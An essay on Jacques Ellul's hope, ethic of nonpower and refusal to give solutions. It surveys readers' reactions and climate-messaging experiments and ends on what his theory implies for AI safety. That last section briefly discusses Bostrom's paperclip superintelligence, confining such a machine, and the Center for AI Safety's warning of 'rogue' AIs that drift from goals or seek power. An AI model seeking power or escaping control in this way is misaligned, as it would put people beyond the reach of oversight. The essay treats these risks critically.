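Chastenet replies that Ellul wanted people to act as if God did not exist and everything depended on them. He also points out that the Protestant belief in salvation by grace alone could have made believers despair or do nothing, and that Ellul, following the sociologist Max Weber, denied that it did. This is fair evidence that people can believe God has settled everything and still work hard. But in Weber's best-known explanation, Calvinists worked hard partly because they were anxious for signs that God had chosen them, and Ellul's belief that God saves everyone removes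 that anxiety. Ellul's own career doesn't settle the matter either, because Romans 8 led him into politics when he was young, and by Chastenet's account he came to believe in universal salvation only in the mid-1960s.

A better reply is that a fixed ending still leaves earlier events open. All of a doctor's patients will die eventually, but she can still give them thirty more years. Similarly, God might save everyone in the end and leave it to us whether there is a famine next year. Gill finds something like this in *Hope in Time of Abandonment*. People with this hope believe that no party or nation is final, so none deserves fanatical loyalty. But Ellul also asks for "a total seriousness applied to the relative", because God took this imperfect world seriously enough to send his Son into it. This is the most convincing version of Ellul's position, but to hold it he would have to give up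 the claim that history would look much the same if nobody did anything.

Ellul may also have been less sure of how things would end than the meditation suggests. Chastenet compares him with the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, who also put hope at the centre of Christian life, but says that Ellul, unlike Moltmann, did not think God's promise was certain to come true. That would give people a real reason to protest against God's silence, but it is hard to reconcile with the "indestructible certainty" that Ellul says he got from Romans 8.

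### Whether the hope is empty

The reviewer in Christianity Today liked Ellul's attack on utopias but found him "rather weak about the practical aspects" of true hope. Ellul had put so much effort into exposing false hopes that he gave too little attention to the real one. He more or less admits this in the book when he says that nobody can talk about hope, only live it.

Ringma agrees that Ellul offers no neat programme for living in hope, but doesn't think this is an oversight. Ellul wanted Christians to keep depending on God's initiative, and with a complete plan they might feel they could manage without God. Ringma also says that Christians must show their hope in how they live, by forgiving people and making peace as Jesus taught in the Beatitudes. This is close to what Ellul called nonpower.

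Ellul's hope is an attitude, not a plan, but it at least rules some things out, including blind loyalty to a party, soothing lies about the state of the world, and giving up after a defeat. It is much less help to someone who has avoided all of these and wants to know what to do next.

In the same issue of the Ellul Forum as Ringma's essay, Mark Baker describes a Honduran friend he calls Eduardo, who tried to live by Ellul's books. Eduardo became mayor of a large city in 1990, hoping to be a different kind of politician. He did some good, but he came to enjoy power, quarrelled with his party's leaders and went to jail on charges of misusing public money. He was eventually found innocent. Later he ran a plastic bottle factory and proposed paying the workers a bonus whenever they produced more than a certain amount. The owner and the other managers refused.

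The workers didn't trust Eduardo either. When he offered them subsidised bicycles instead, all 120 of them met, turned the bicycles down and asked for an emergency loan fund. He agreed, and the company matched what they paid in. The workers began to look after one another. One man who had learned to run a machine taught the others rather than keep the skill to himself. Production rose, and after about eighteen months the owner told Eduardo to pay the original bonus, because profits were so high that he faced a much larger tax bill.

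Eduardo's hope was not empty, because it led him to do specific things and to keep trying after the first attempts failed. But an atheist who listened to his staff might have done the same, and the owner paid because of output and tax, not because anyone had persuaded him to care about justice. Baker took a lesson from the "Meditation on Inutility". He had been reading Ellul to learn in advance which actions would be useless so that he could avoid them, but Ellul thought nobody could know that, because "the acts I think indifferent might be the very ones that God retains".

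## Why Ellul refused to give solutions, and what he offered instead

In a passage that Gill quotes, Ellul warns readers that he won't offer "pre-fabricated socio-political solutions" and says he only wants to help Christians work out for themselves what their involvement in the modern world means. This is exasperating after reading four hundred pages about a world with no way out. But Ellul had reasons for refusing, and he did offer solutions more often than his reputation suggests.

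### Why he refused

One reason Ellul refused to give solutions follows from his definition of technique. Matlack says that Ellul tended to reject the usual remedies as either useless or too caught up in technique themselves. If a government accepted his diagnosis and founded a ministry to limit technique, the ministry would need statistics, experts to rank the harms, inspectors, annual targets and a publicity campaign. Within a few years it would become the kind of technical organisation Ellul criticised. But it might close some dangerous factories in the meantime, so while this argument is a good reason to distrust grand plans, it doesn't justify rejecting all plans.

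Ellul also thought a ready answer would take the choice away from the reader. He told Menninger that he wrote to provoke reflection and to "oblige the reader to choose for himself a course of action". A reader who sold his car because Ellul told him to would only be following a different expert. Ellul believed that a Christian reaches a practical position by living through the contradiction between faith and the facts, and "never out of adherence to an integrated system". But he could have described several options and still left the choice to the reader, as a doctor can with treatments, and people new to a problem usually need that kind of help.

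Ellul's model was the biblical prophet, who in his reading reveals what is really going on and leaves the king to decide. Gill thinks this describes Ellul's own work very well. But the prophets in 2 Kings were more practical than that. Elisha tells Naaman, a Syrian general with leprosy, to wash seven times in the Jordan, and he tells a widow in debt to borrow all her neighbours' empty jars. Isaiah treats King Hezekiah's boil with a cake of figs. Ellul could rightly say that these were orders for one occasion and not a programme, but Elisha still told the widow what to do next.

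### The conditions of 1962

"The Technological Order", Ellul's paper for the Santa Barbara conference, has a short checklist near the end. It doesn't contain a solution, but it names five conditions that he thought any solution would have to meet:

- People have to become aware of the problem and diagnose it correctly.
- They have to destroy the myth of technology, meaning the belief that it is sacred or that it carries history towards freedom.
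- They have to learn to use technical goods with detachment and some humour, so that they could refuse them.
- Philosophers have to return to questions that make a difference to how people live.
- Technicians and the critics of technique have to talk to each other.

Most of these are changes in how people think, and none is a law or an institution. They are also only necessary conditions, so a society could meet all five and still not free itself from technique, just as people who have stopped revering their cars will still drive to work if there is no bus.

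The last condition is the most practical, but Ellul thought it was very hard to meet because technicians live in a closed world and are sure they are doing good. Although he stayed in Bordeaux, the conference was a small attempt to meet it, since it put his paper in front of engineers and scientists for a week.

Ellul listed the conditions for a solution, so he presumably thought one was possible. But Matlack reports that in the same paper Ellul said technique was suppressing those conditions. His 1964 foreword has the same difficulty, since people could change course if they woke up, but technique was putting them to sleep.

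### Nonpower

Ellul's main positive proposal was an ethic of nonpower. It means, in words Matlack quotes from a late essay, that "man will agree not to do all he is capable of". Rognon explains nonpower by contrasting it with powerlessness. A man who walks to work because he has no car is powerless in that respect, while his neighbour who leaves his own fast car in the garage is practising nonpower.

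Ellul took the idea of nonpower from the life of Jesus, who according to the Gospels could have called on legions of angels when soldiers arrested him, but chose not to. For Ellul, it meant not using power even to defend one's own life. Rognon gives milder, everyday examples, such as driving more slowly, refusing to compete with colleagues, and teaching children to cooperate. On a larger scale, nonpower means leaving an innovation alone while its effects are uncertain.

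Nonpower includes nonviolence, but Ellul was unhappy that admirers of Gandhi often defended nonviolence by showing that it worked. He thought a movement that argues this way has already accepted efficiency as its standard and will turn to violence as soon as violence looks more promising. He wanted people to be able to say that something was inefficient and still right.

In his essays on ethics for a technical society, Ellul set three other principles beside nonpower: freedom, conflict and transgression. Freedom means keeping a critical distance from technique. Rognon says people can do this while still using technique, as long as they treat it as a simple means again. Conflict means keeping disagreements alive, because technique tends to smooth them out. If planners use a traffic model to decide where a new road goes, the shopkeepers, cyclists and bus drivers never argue over the route.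 Ellul thought a society needed such arguments to stay alive.

Transgression means breaking the rules that matter to technical society. Ellul wasn't impressed by people who broke sexual taboos, because production didn't depend on those taboos. He had in mind the rule that Rognon calls Gabor's law, after the physicist Dennis Gabor, which holds that people will do whatever is technically possible. Rognon says that Ellul, in his ethic, treats this law as a false god and refuses to accept it as fate.

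He also quotes Ellul's remark that "it is not technique which subjugates us, but the sacred transferred onto technique". The remark brings Ellul much closer to Mumford, who thought the machine's power depended on people's belief in it. If Ellul meant it literally, technique is much less autonomous than *The Technological Society* makes it sound, because people can stop treating it as sacred.

Nonpower also supplies what the 1964 foreword lacked, at least one kind of act that can change the course of technique without adding to it. The worry there was that Ellul counts every effective method as more technique, which would make effective resistance impossible by definition. But declining to do something isn't a method. If the staff of a laboratory could build a new weapon and decide not to, the world has one weapon fewer than it would have had, and nobody had to invent a better technique. So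 Ellul's definition doesn't force him into fatalism about society.

He then nearly gives up this advantage. In *Theology and Technique* he says that nonpower "is not efficient, and for that very reason" is the only path critical of the technical system. Yet in *What I Believe* he says that only nonpower has a chance to save the world, which would be a very large effect. Perhaps he meant that it works only for people who aren't trying to make it work, as an insomniac may fall asleep once he stops trying. That is coherent, but Ellul says very little about how a world of people who hold back from using power would come about.

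### The revolution he wanted

Ellul kept using the word "revolution" even after watching several revolutions fail. In *Autopsy of Revolution* (1969), he defines a revolt as a refusal of conditions that people can no longer stand. A revolution adds an idea of what should replace those conditions and tries to build it into institutions. He argues that success, size and bloodshed don't separate the two. Two thirds of France rose against the revolutionary government in 1794, and he still calls that a revolt, while Geneva had a revolution with hardly any disorder. In practice, the institutions that modern revolutions built had mostly made the state stronger.

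Ellul called the last chapter of his book "Necessary Revolution". Unlike Marx, he meant that people needed the revolution, not that history would bring it about. It would be a revolution against both the state and technical society. People would have to accept less efficiency, less comfort, fewer great public works and a decline in mass culture, and he thought anyone unwilling to accept these losses wasn't ready for it. Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023) highlights his view that the revolution would have to attack people's roles, behaviour and beliefs as well as their institutions.

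Ellul recommended beginning with contemplation. He thought a society that runs on constant activity has no use for it, though many factory owners could accept contemplative workers who still turned up on time. But his point was that people who never stop to think will carry their old habits into whatever they build next, and the revolutions he had studied give this some support.

DeMeulemeester (1997), in *Freedom and Determinism in the Work of Jacques Ellul*, thinks that critics misread this revolution when they treat it as a political programme or a utopia. He reads it as a change in how a person sees the world, which nobody can decide to have and which happens to people much as a conversion does. That fits Ellul's own sudden conversion, but it is hard to reconcile with his wish to make readers choose for themselves. If I can't will the decisive change, telling me to choose it is not much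 use, and a critic could fairly say that Ellul had moved the fatalism from society to the individual. DeMeulemeester answers that people can still choose to listen sympathetically to others, and that such listening can start the change.

In 1982 Ellul published a programme, which his critics rarely mention, in *Changer de révolution* ("changing revolutions"). According to the publisher's notice for the Brazilian edition, *Mudar de revolução*, he argued that industrial society as such creates a proletariat, so communist countries had one too. The Soviet and Chinese revolutions had enlarged it, and development in poorer countries would do the same. But he thought the conditions of the 1980s, especially computing, had made a much more radical revolution possible, in which people could use the technology that had enslaved them to free themselves.

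Ellul wanted Western industry to produce what poor countries needed and ask for nothing in return. Western states would give up their military power and break up their central bureaucracies. Automation would cut the working day to a couple of hours, and small computers would let small groups run their own affairs. Most governments would consider these proposals absurd, but they are solutions. They are also hard to reconcile with his older claim that a technique's uses are built into it, because here the same computers could serve a bureaucracy or help dissolve it.

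By the time he wrote *The Technological Bluff* (1988), Ellul thought the chance had gone. Governments and large companies had used computers to strengthen the organisations they already had. He wrote that the game was lost and that the technical system had escaped human direction for good. Taken alone, this is fatalism about society, at least from 1988 onwards. But it also implies that the game could have been won a few years earlier, which a fatalist would deny. At the end of the book, he also says that people who know how little room they have can still find cracks in the system and live freely in them.

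Ellul gave up on the computer rather quickly, when personal computers were only about ten years old and few people outside universities had used the internet. Volunteers later used both to write free software and a free encyclopedia, working in scattered groups with no boss, which is close to what he had hoped for. Very large companies also grew up on the same network, so he wasn't entirely wrong. But six years was too short a trial to establish that the technology had permanently escaped human control.

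### Acting without counting on results

After 1988, a reader might reasonably ask why anyone should bother. Ellul had answered long before in the "Meditation on Inutility", which the International Jacques Ellul Society's *The Ellul Forum* (2023) reprints. He says there that people may call their work useless only after they have done it. He takes this rule from a saying of Jesus in Luke's gospel, that servants who have done everything they were told to do should call themselves unworthy.

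Ellul also notices that the servants in the saying call themselves unworthy, whereas God tells them in another passage, "Well done, good and faithful servant". Those who come before God boasting of their successes get a harsher reception. Ellul wants people to view their own projects with some distance and humour, as he wanted them to view their cars in 1962, but he isn't saying that human work is worthless in God's eyes.

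This is good advice for avoiding burnout and vanity. A campaigner who needs to win will be tempted to cheat and may collapse when she loses, while one who thinks the work is right in itself can lose and keep going. But she still has to choose between campaigns, and the meditation gives her no way to judge which of them is likely to help.

Ellul's own practice seems to have been more sensible than his theory on this point. In a preface to the radio interviews with Ellul, Vanderburg describes how Ellul thought people should test their understanding of society. They act on their best interpretation of what is happening, then watch what follows. They carry on if events bear them out and think again if not, which requires paying attention to results.

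### What Ellul did himself

Ellul spent much of his life on practical work, and he judged it by what it achieved. He says in the interviews that he "looked for areas of action" where one could affect society.

During the war, Ellul carried messages between Resistance groups and joined their discussions of tactics. Matlack says that he helped Jewish families and resistance fighters reach the free zone, often by arranging forged papers. A forged identity card is itself an example of technique, since it needs the right paper, stamp and signature and is judged only by whether it fools the policeman. But Ellul used it against a highly methodical police state, and it would be wrong to say that he had merely added one more technique.

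At the Liberation he joined the Bordeaux city administration, where, as he told Gill in a 1984 interview, he dealt with public works and commerce and ran into corruption and bureaucracy. He left within a year, and gave up politics altogether in 1947. He says he could easily have become a minister after the war but didn't want to. Declining power within his reach looks like nonpower, but the reason he gives, that politicians can't change anything, is a complaint about efficiency.

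He then tried to set up a parallel university. He took his best students into the mountains for weeks or months at a time to do hard physical work and discuss society critically, until he was too old to camp. His long effort to reform the church failed, but he later helped change how French Protestants train their pastors. He counted this as a success, though he thought it was too early to see the results.

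Ellul worked with young offenders from 1958 to 1976, beginning with the *blousons noirs*, leather-jacketed gangs who frightened respectable French people at the time. Officials called these teenagers maladjusted, and Ellul's group asked whether the teenagers or society was maladjusted. He says it took them twenty years to persuade the police, the courts and the government to take the question seriously. By the time of the interviews, the government had turned against this approach and was cracking down again. Ellul had already warned that one should never believe in victory in such matters.

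From 1968 he also helped form environmental groups that fought the state's plan to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism. The authorities promised both as much tourism as possible and full protection for nature, which Ellul called a lie. He enjoyed the fight because it set him against bureaucracy, capitalism and the authority of technicians, the three things he most despised. He complained, among other things, that the planners' projects were full of technical errors. This was a shrewd argument to use with planners, but it concerned competence, so a better-run scheme would have answered it.

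He summed up his approach as "think globally, act locally", and said he didn't believe in action at the level of the president of the Republic. His record gives this some support, because his projects with teenagers and on the coast went better than his work in the city or the national church. Neither of those two projects overturned technical society, but in both, ordinary people changed what officials did, at least for a time, which counts against the more extreme parts of his sociology.

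### Whether nonpower could spread

Matlack, who likes the ethic of nonpower, admits that Ellul leaves it unclear how it would take effect. DeMeulemeester's account of language partly explains how it could. If a person can change by making a real effort to understand someone else's words, much as Vanderburg changed after reading a chapter and a half of *The Technological Society*, then nonpower could spread from one reader or listener to the next. Religions have spread in roughly this way, so the idea isn't absurd. But the process is slow, nobody can plan it, and Ellul believed propaganda and entertainment were reaching far more people every day.

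The ethic is also more individual than collective. Eduardo, the Honduran mayor, tells of a friend, a surgeon, who lost a young girl on the operating table after she ate half a banana laced with rat poison from a rubbish dump. The surgeon decided that saving people one at a time was no longer enough in a country that exports bananas, and he ran for office. Eduardo had advised against it, and says the other politicians destroyed his friend. Ellul could have predicted that, but if the surgeon had stayed in his operating room and practised nonpower, children would still have been eating from the dump.

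Ellul did have a collective politics. He called for "positions in which we reject and struggle with the state" (International Jacques Ellul Society, 2006), and hoped that many kinds of associations would grow up outside the state and be strong enough to oppose it. He sympathised with anarchists for the same reason. He believed that a fully anarchist society was impossible, but that the struggle for one was still essential. However, he never explained how an association could be strong enough to oppose a state while choosing not to use all of its strength.

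Rivals remain a problem for restraint, since Ellul himself argued that those who refuse a technique lose to those who adopt it. How serious the problem is depends on the case. When one driver slows down, the road becomes a little safer whatever other drivers do. But if any one of ten laboratories could release a dangerous invention, all ten have to hold back. If each has a 90% chance of doing so, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten will is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With thirty laboratories it is about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a dangerous invention can be released even when nearly every laboratory holds back.

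The obvious remedy is an agreement enforced by inspectors, which Ellul would call a technique. He could also reply that a Christian should be willing to lose. That is noble for someone who risks only himself, but a government that holds back also puts its citizens at risk. Ellul didn't ask France to hold back in 1940. He said the fighting had been necessary, and he helped with it.

Those who show restraint don't always lose, however. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. Three years later, governments agreed on a treaty banning such weapons, which most countries have since joined. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, but the United States came to no obvious harm. This was partly because it had kept its nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers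 had thought the biological weapons were of little military use. Ellul would have wanted Nixon to give them up even if they had been decisive, and a government that has done that is much harder to find.

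## Whether a hopeless diagnosis makes readers act or give up

Ellul denied being a fatalist, but he thought that sounding somewhat fatalistic in his books could move readers to act, an idea he credited to Marx. In the Menninger interview, which Gill quotes, he said that people who believe "things will resolve themselves" do nothing, while people who see their situation as deadlocked and tragic will try to change it. In his view, Marx described the workers' situation as hopeless because he knew that a worker who saw it that way would start looking for a way out, and Ellul added that "he'll find it."

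This is a prediction about how readers will react, and it could be wrong even if everything Ellul wrote about technique is true. His account of Marx also omits the promise of victory. Marx told workers that capitalism was ruining them, but he also told them they would win, and the *Communist Manifesto* calls their victory inevitable. Ellul describes a terrible present without guaranteeing a better future, so the fact that Marxism recruited millions of people is poor evidence that his own diagnosis will move readers to act.

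The word "deadlock" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a problem won't go away by itself, or that nobody can do anything about it. A man who is told that his leaking roof won't mend itself will probably call a roofer, but if he is told that no roofer can mend it, he will just put a bucket under the leak. Ellul's bet depends on readers taking the first meaning, but *The Technological Society* often suggests the second.

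### What some of his readers did

Ellul's most notorious reader is Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people. According to *The Skeleton Key*, the FBI had worked out long before agents found the books in his cabin that the killer knew Ellul's writings very well. His brother said that *The Technological Society* had become Kaczynski's "bible". Kaczynski had also corresponded briefly with Ellul.

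Kaczynski didn't give up. He decided that nobody could reform industrial society, looked for another way out, and chose murder. His case fits Ellul's prediction uncomfortably well, because Ellul predicted only that desperate people would look for a way out, not which one they would choose. Critics who worry that Ellul makes readers passive may be worrying about the wrong danger.

It is much less clear that Ellul turned Kaczynski into a killer. Kaczynski said in 1998 that the book had delighted him because Ellul was "saying what I have already been thinking". He didn't own Ellul's theological books, which argue against using power. They might not have changed his mind anyway, because he was an agnostic who wanted nothing to do with organised religion. Many other people have read only Ellul's sociology without hurting anyone.

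Eduardo, the Honduran mayor, had read *The Political Illusion* and Ellul's study of 2 Kings before he first ran for office. His friend Mark Baker, who read the books with him, says in the Ellul Forum that he took Ellul to be warning them off politics. Baker admits this was easy for him because he had no realistic chance of holding office. Eduardo came from a political family and thought the warning would help him do the job differently.

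He first tested this in 1985, when he worked on his uncle's presidential campaign. He promised crowds justice and land reform, while the men beside him on the stage talked about the houses, farms and cars they were going to buy. In a tape he sent Baker a few months later, he confessed that he had begun to enjoy "the sweet taste of power" and said that he had failed.

Four years later he ran for mayor anyway and won by three to one. He helped some landless people get land, and he started projects in which residents did the work themselves. The elders of his party asked why he was paving a road in a district that mostly voted for the other side. His mother and an aide who ran errands told him he was changing, but he ignored them. By his own account, he used good aims to justify questionable methods. The quarrel with his party ended with him losing his office and going to jail.

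When he next met Baker, more than ten years later, he pulled him aside and said, "Ellul was right!" Yet he insists that Ellul "is not calling for inactivity". He has turned down requests to run again, but he still advises local candidates and warns them about power. They don't listen, just as he didn't listen to his mother. The book didn't keep him out of politics or protect him once he was in. It mainly helped him understand afterwards what had happened, which is valuable but isn't what Ellul promised Menninger.

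The French degrowth movement, which wants societies to stop pursuing endless economic growth, is a more encouraging case. Christian Roy describes its debt to Ellul in a 2020 review for the Ellul Forum. Serge Latouche, the economist who made *décroissance* the movement's rallying cry, dedicated a 1995 book to Ellul's memory and accepts much of his diagnosis. But he finds "world-weary fatalism" in Ellul's view of history. He thinks Ellul overrated how well large technical systems work and hardly considered that the disasters they cause might teach people to question them.

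Latouche says that degrowth has a practical side that is "almost absent in Ellul". As an atheist, he couldn't share Ellul's hope in God, so he turned to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who recommended pessimism of the intellect and optimism of the will. Latouche looked for a way out, as Ellul predicted, but he had to supply the optimism himself. He also had other teachers, so we can't credit Ellul alone for that search. Bernard Charbonneau, the old friend to whom Ellul said he owed his key insights, shared much of the diagnosis and still proposed fairly detailed steps in the same book, such as massive fines for damage to people or nature.

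Ellul also had admirers among American Christians who opposed the Vietnam War, including William Stringfellow, an Episcopalian lawyer who wrote the introduction to a 1967 edition of *The Presence of the Kingdom*. In 1970 the FBI arrested Daniel Berrigan at Stringfellow's house. Berrigan, a Jesuit priest, was on the run after his conviction for burning draft files. Prosecutors charged Stringfellow with harbouring him, but a judge dismissed the case. Gill, reviewing *The Ethics of Freedom* in 1976, wrote that Ellul gives "all activists pause" and then sends them "back into the fray". But he was praising the book in which Ellul explains how people can be free, so we can learn little from his remark about readers who had only *The Technological Society*.

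These cases disprove the claim that Ellul's diagnosis always makes people give up. They don't show how often readers give up, because those who do rarely leave any record. The people in these cases were also unusual before they read the book. Eduardo grew up in politics, and Stringfellow had been a campaigning lawyer in Harlem in the 1950s. To find out how a bleak message affects ordinary people, researchers need to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with people who didn't receive it.

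### Experiments with bleak messages

Psychologists have tested this many times with messages about climate change. The messages take minutes to read, and most describe a terrible threat without saying that nobody can stop it, so the studies test the first meaning of "deadlock" better than the second.

In one of the largest experiments, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a team led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kim Doell tested eleven messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The message meant to arouse negative emotions increased sharing of climate information on social media the most. But none of the eleven got people to do more of a dull number-checking task that paid for tree planting, and some made them do less. In an article for Resilience, members of the team imagined a discouraged reader who posts "catastrophic memes" while the world burns. These findings fit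 Ellul's view that entertainment uses up people's discontent.

The gloomy message did slightly better on another task. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues tested 3,055 people in six countries who had already taken part in the larger project (*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, 2025). In each round, participants could rest for ten seconds and earn a small donation to charity, or click boxes quickly and earn a bigger one. Half the rounds paid a climate charity and half paid a food charity. People who had received the gloomy message chose to work for the climate, relative to food, about 3% more than people who had read something unrelated.

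That result weakly supports Ellul. The gloomy message had no clear effect on the researchers' other measure, which used a mathematical model to separate motivation from inconsistent choices. They also tested eleven messages, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. If no message worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%. Three messages passed consistently, so they probably weren't all false positives, but this one might have been.

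Other researchers found no benefit. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (2024), people who read doom-and-gloom arguments about the cost of inaction were no more willing to sort pictures for an environmental cause than people who read neutral information. When the researchers pooled all their data, the doom-and-gloom group was slightly less willing.

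The evidence doesn't show that cheerful messages work much better. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested the ten messages that researchers cite most on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations, which a few paragraphs of any kind rarely do.

*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) is the most direct recent attack on doom messaging. In the study, 521 British adults rated how manipulative they found a set of headlines. Each extra point of manipulation they saw in the doom headlines, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.13-point lower intention to act, on a five-point scale. The paper concludes that campaigners should reconsider using doom to mobilise people, but this association doesn't show that doom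 headlines themselves reduce the intention to act.

But everyone in the experiment saw the doom headlines, so there was nobody to compare them with. Half the participants had also watched a video about emotional manipulation, which raised how manipulative they rated the headlines from 4.40 to 5.34. If finding the headlines manipulative made people less willing to act, that rise should have lowered their intention to act by about 0.12. Instead, intention averaged 3.32 in that group and 3.28 in the other. It seems more likely that people who already cared less about the climate were quicker to call the headlines manipulative.

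A small survey offers some evidence of how people react to a similar message about AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

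Soares co-wrote the book, the audience chose to come, and there was no comparison group. The survey also measured beliefs, not what people did afterward. Still, people who thought nothing could help would have little reason to call the problem a priority, so the event doesn't seem to have left this audience in despair. The book's title may have helped, because it begins with "if" and so makes the warning conditional.

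### Whether it helps to feel able to do something

Psychologists call the belief that a group can achieve its goals "collective efficacy". Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, review a theory that people who hold this belief strongly treat a threat as a challenge, while people who hold it weakly may deny the threat. They also suggest that trust in government matters, because someone who expects the government to act can treat a warning as a reason to push for action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) makes a similar point about individuals, who may worry but still do nothing because they think their own actions don't matter.

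If this is right, Ellul made his task harder by describing an enormous threat and then, in *The Political Illusion*, attacking the belief that governments can deal with it.

The best evidence that a sense of efficacy helps comes from Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026). *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently successful one described campaigns that had worked and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised public advocacy, such as agreeing to attend a march or share a video, by 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations), and political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives, by 6 points (0.16 standard deviations). Follow-up analyses suggested that the message worked mainly by making people feel their efforts could succeed. Messages that relied on guilt and anger did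 worse on average, according to Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate*.

Alarm and encouragement are compatible, however. Another of the most effective messages told people to stop the pollution of America's sacred landscapes "before it is too late", and it did about as well as the encouraging one on most measures. It was the best at getting people to give real money, while a patriotic message was the best at getting them to write letters, which the researchers delivered.

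A few hopeful phrases may not be enough to make readers act. Markowitz, Slovic and Slovic (2025), in *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, reworded the conclusion of a dire scientific report on the climate to be more encouraging. For example, they changed humanity's future from one that "hangs in the balance" to one that "rests in our capable hands". Among 403 Americans, the new wording made Democrats more willing to act and more confident that action would help, but had no significant effect on Republicans. In a second experiment with 702 people, the benefit disappeared.

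The second experiment also included a group who read nothing. Readers of the original dire text were not significantly less willing to act than this group, which is some evidence against critics who think bleak writing paralyses people. But each group had only about 175 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) tested a course closer in length to reading a serious book. They gave 31 university students in the Netherlands six three-hour classes, which included success stories and introductions to activists, and compared them with 27 students who didn't take the course. The students who took it became more active in campaigning and civic life than those who didn't, and their rise in activism was associated with a growing belief that change can start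 at the grassroots. Their scores for emotional engagement, which covers feelings such as fear and guilt, also rose, so they became more active without needing to feel better about the climate.

The study was small, and the researchers couldn't assign students to the groups at random. They also excluded 29 of the 63 people who signed up for the course, because those 29 attended fewer than three classes. Students who stick with eighteen hours of climate lessons are probably easier than most to persuade to become activists.

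The nearest thing to an experiment on *The Political Illusion* is *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* (2024), which followed a panel of citizens as they learned about cutting a country's net emissions to zero. They tended to become more pessimistic as they learned more about the obstacles. The researchers attribute this to people thinking that only the state could do the job and not trusting it to. That is the second kind of deadlock, in which nobody who could fix the problem is going to. This result should have worried Ellul most, even though the panel was too small to test the link statistically and becoming pessimistic isn't the same as giving up.

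### How good a bet it was

Ellul might have objected to this evidence, since testing 17 messages to see which moves the public most is a clear example of technique. But he said he wrote as he did to provoke a reaction, so it is fair to ask whether his method works.

The first half of Ellul's bet, that people do nothing when they expect things to sort themselves out, is plausible. Troy and colleagues cite an experiment in which pessimistic messages produced stronger intentions to act than optimistic ones, and they note that some researchers worry that reassurance makes people complacent. Ellul had good reason to attack the belief that progress would take care of everything.

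The second half is much less well supported. On its own, a gloomy message seems to make people post more, but it seems to change how hard they work by a few percent at most, and sometimes they work less. People seem more likely to act when they also believe that acting could succeed, though even that effect is modest and doesn't always appear. There is little sign in these studies that despair gets people to do anything about the climate, though it may still be a necessary stage on the way to faith, as Kierkegaard taught Ellul.

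None of these studies tested a book like Ellul's. Gill says Ellul wrote mainly for intellectuals, especially on the political left and in the churches, rather than for the general public, and many of them already belonged to groups that could act. A book can also take years to have an effect. Eduardo first read Ellul in the early 1980s. He was keen to go into politics when he finished *The Political Illusion*, and he took in the warning about power only after he had been to jail. An experiment that questioned him ten minutes after he finished the book would have missed that later effect.

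Even so, the readers who put Ellul's diagnosis to good use mostly had another reason to think action was worthwhile. Latouche drew his from Gramsci and Stringfellow from his faith. The last chapter of *The Technological Society* doesn't give readers such a reason, so they needed one of their own.

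## What the theory implies for technical work on AI safety

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. Many work on alignment, which means getting a system to do what people want. They approach it as engineers, by changing how a model learns, testing it, and writing software to monitor it. If Ellul was right, this is a problem, because they are using technique to control technique.

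In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Heystee (2023) applies the theory to two well-known sources of warnings about AI and argues that both have misunderstood the danger. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a machine far more intelligent than people that might turn the whole planet into a paperclip factory because somebody told it to make paperclips. The other is the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that warned in 2023 of "rogue" AIs that pursue flawed goals, drift from their original goals, or seek power.

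### Heystee's three objections

Heystee objects that Bostrom and the Center look for the threat in one particular machine. Bostrom, for instance, discusses physically confining a superintelligence, which makes sense only if the threat has a location. Technique has no location because it is the way nearly every office, school and factory already runs, so it can't be switched off or reprogrammed. That is true of technique, but a particular machine can also be dangerous. Heystee also mentions that the Center expects competition to push developers into neglecting safety, so the Center is worried about more than one bad machine.

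He also objects that they assume people can still redirect the development of AI. In his view, new techniques arise because earlier ones created problems, and nobody can accept the good ones without the bad. He thinks Ellul would trace image recognition and language software to the need to process huge quantities of data rather than to curiosity or the hope of profit. But much of that data was a problem only for companies that wanted to make money from it, so profit is still part of the explanation.

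Heystee expects our ability to direct technical development to be "marginal at best". Even that could matter a great deal, because with eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. In a footnote, he also concedes that society could change direction if enough individuals took a stand, as Ellul had said in his 1964 foreword.

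Heystee's main objection is that Bostrom and the Center put the loss of control in the future, which implies that people are in charge of machines now. He calls something out of control if it works against human purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again, and he thinks technological society already fits that description.

He says, though, that Bostrom and the Center seem to make a reasonable case for their warnings, and he is happy to defer to them on how likely a rogue superintelligence is. He only wants to keep those warnings from obscuring what is happening now.

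### Two ways to lose control

Heystee calls technique "out-of-control" but refuses to call it "rogue", because a rogue machine would frustrate people and they would know it. Technique mostly doesn't frustrate people, since schools and employers teach them to want what it offers, and so they take part willingly.

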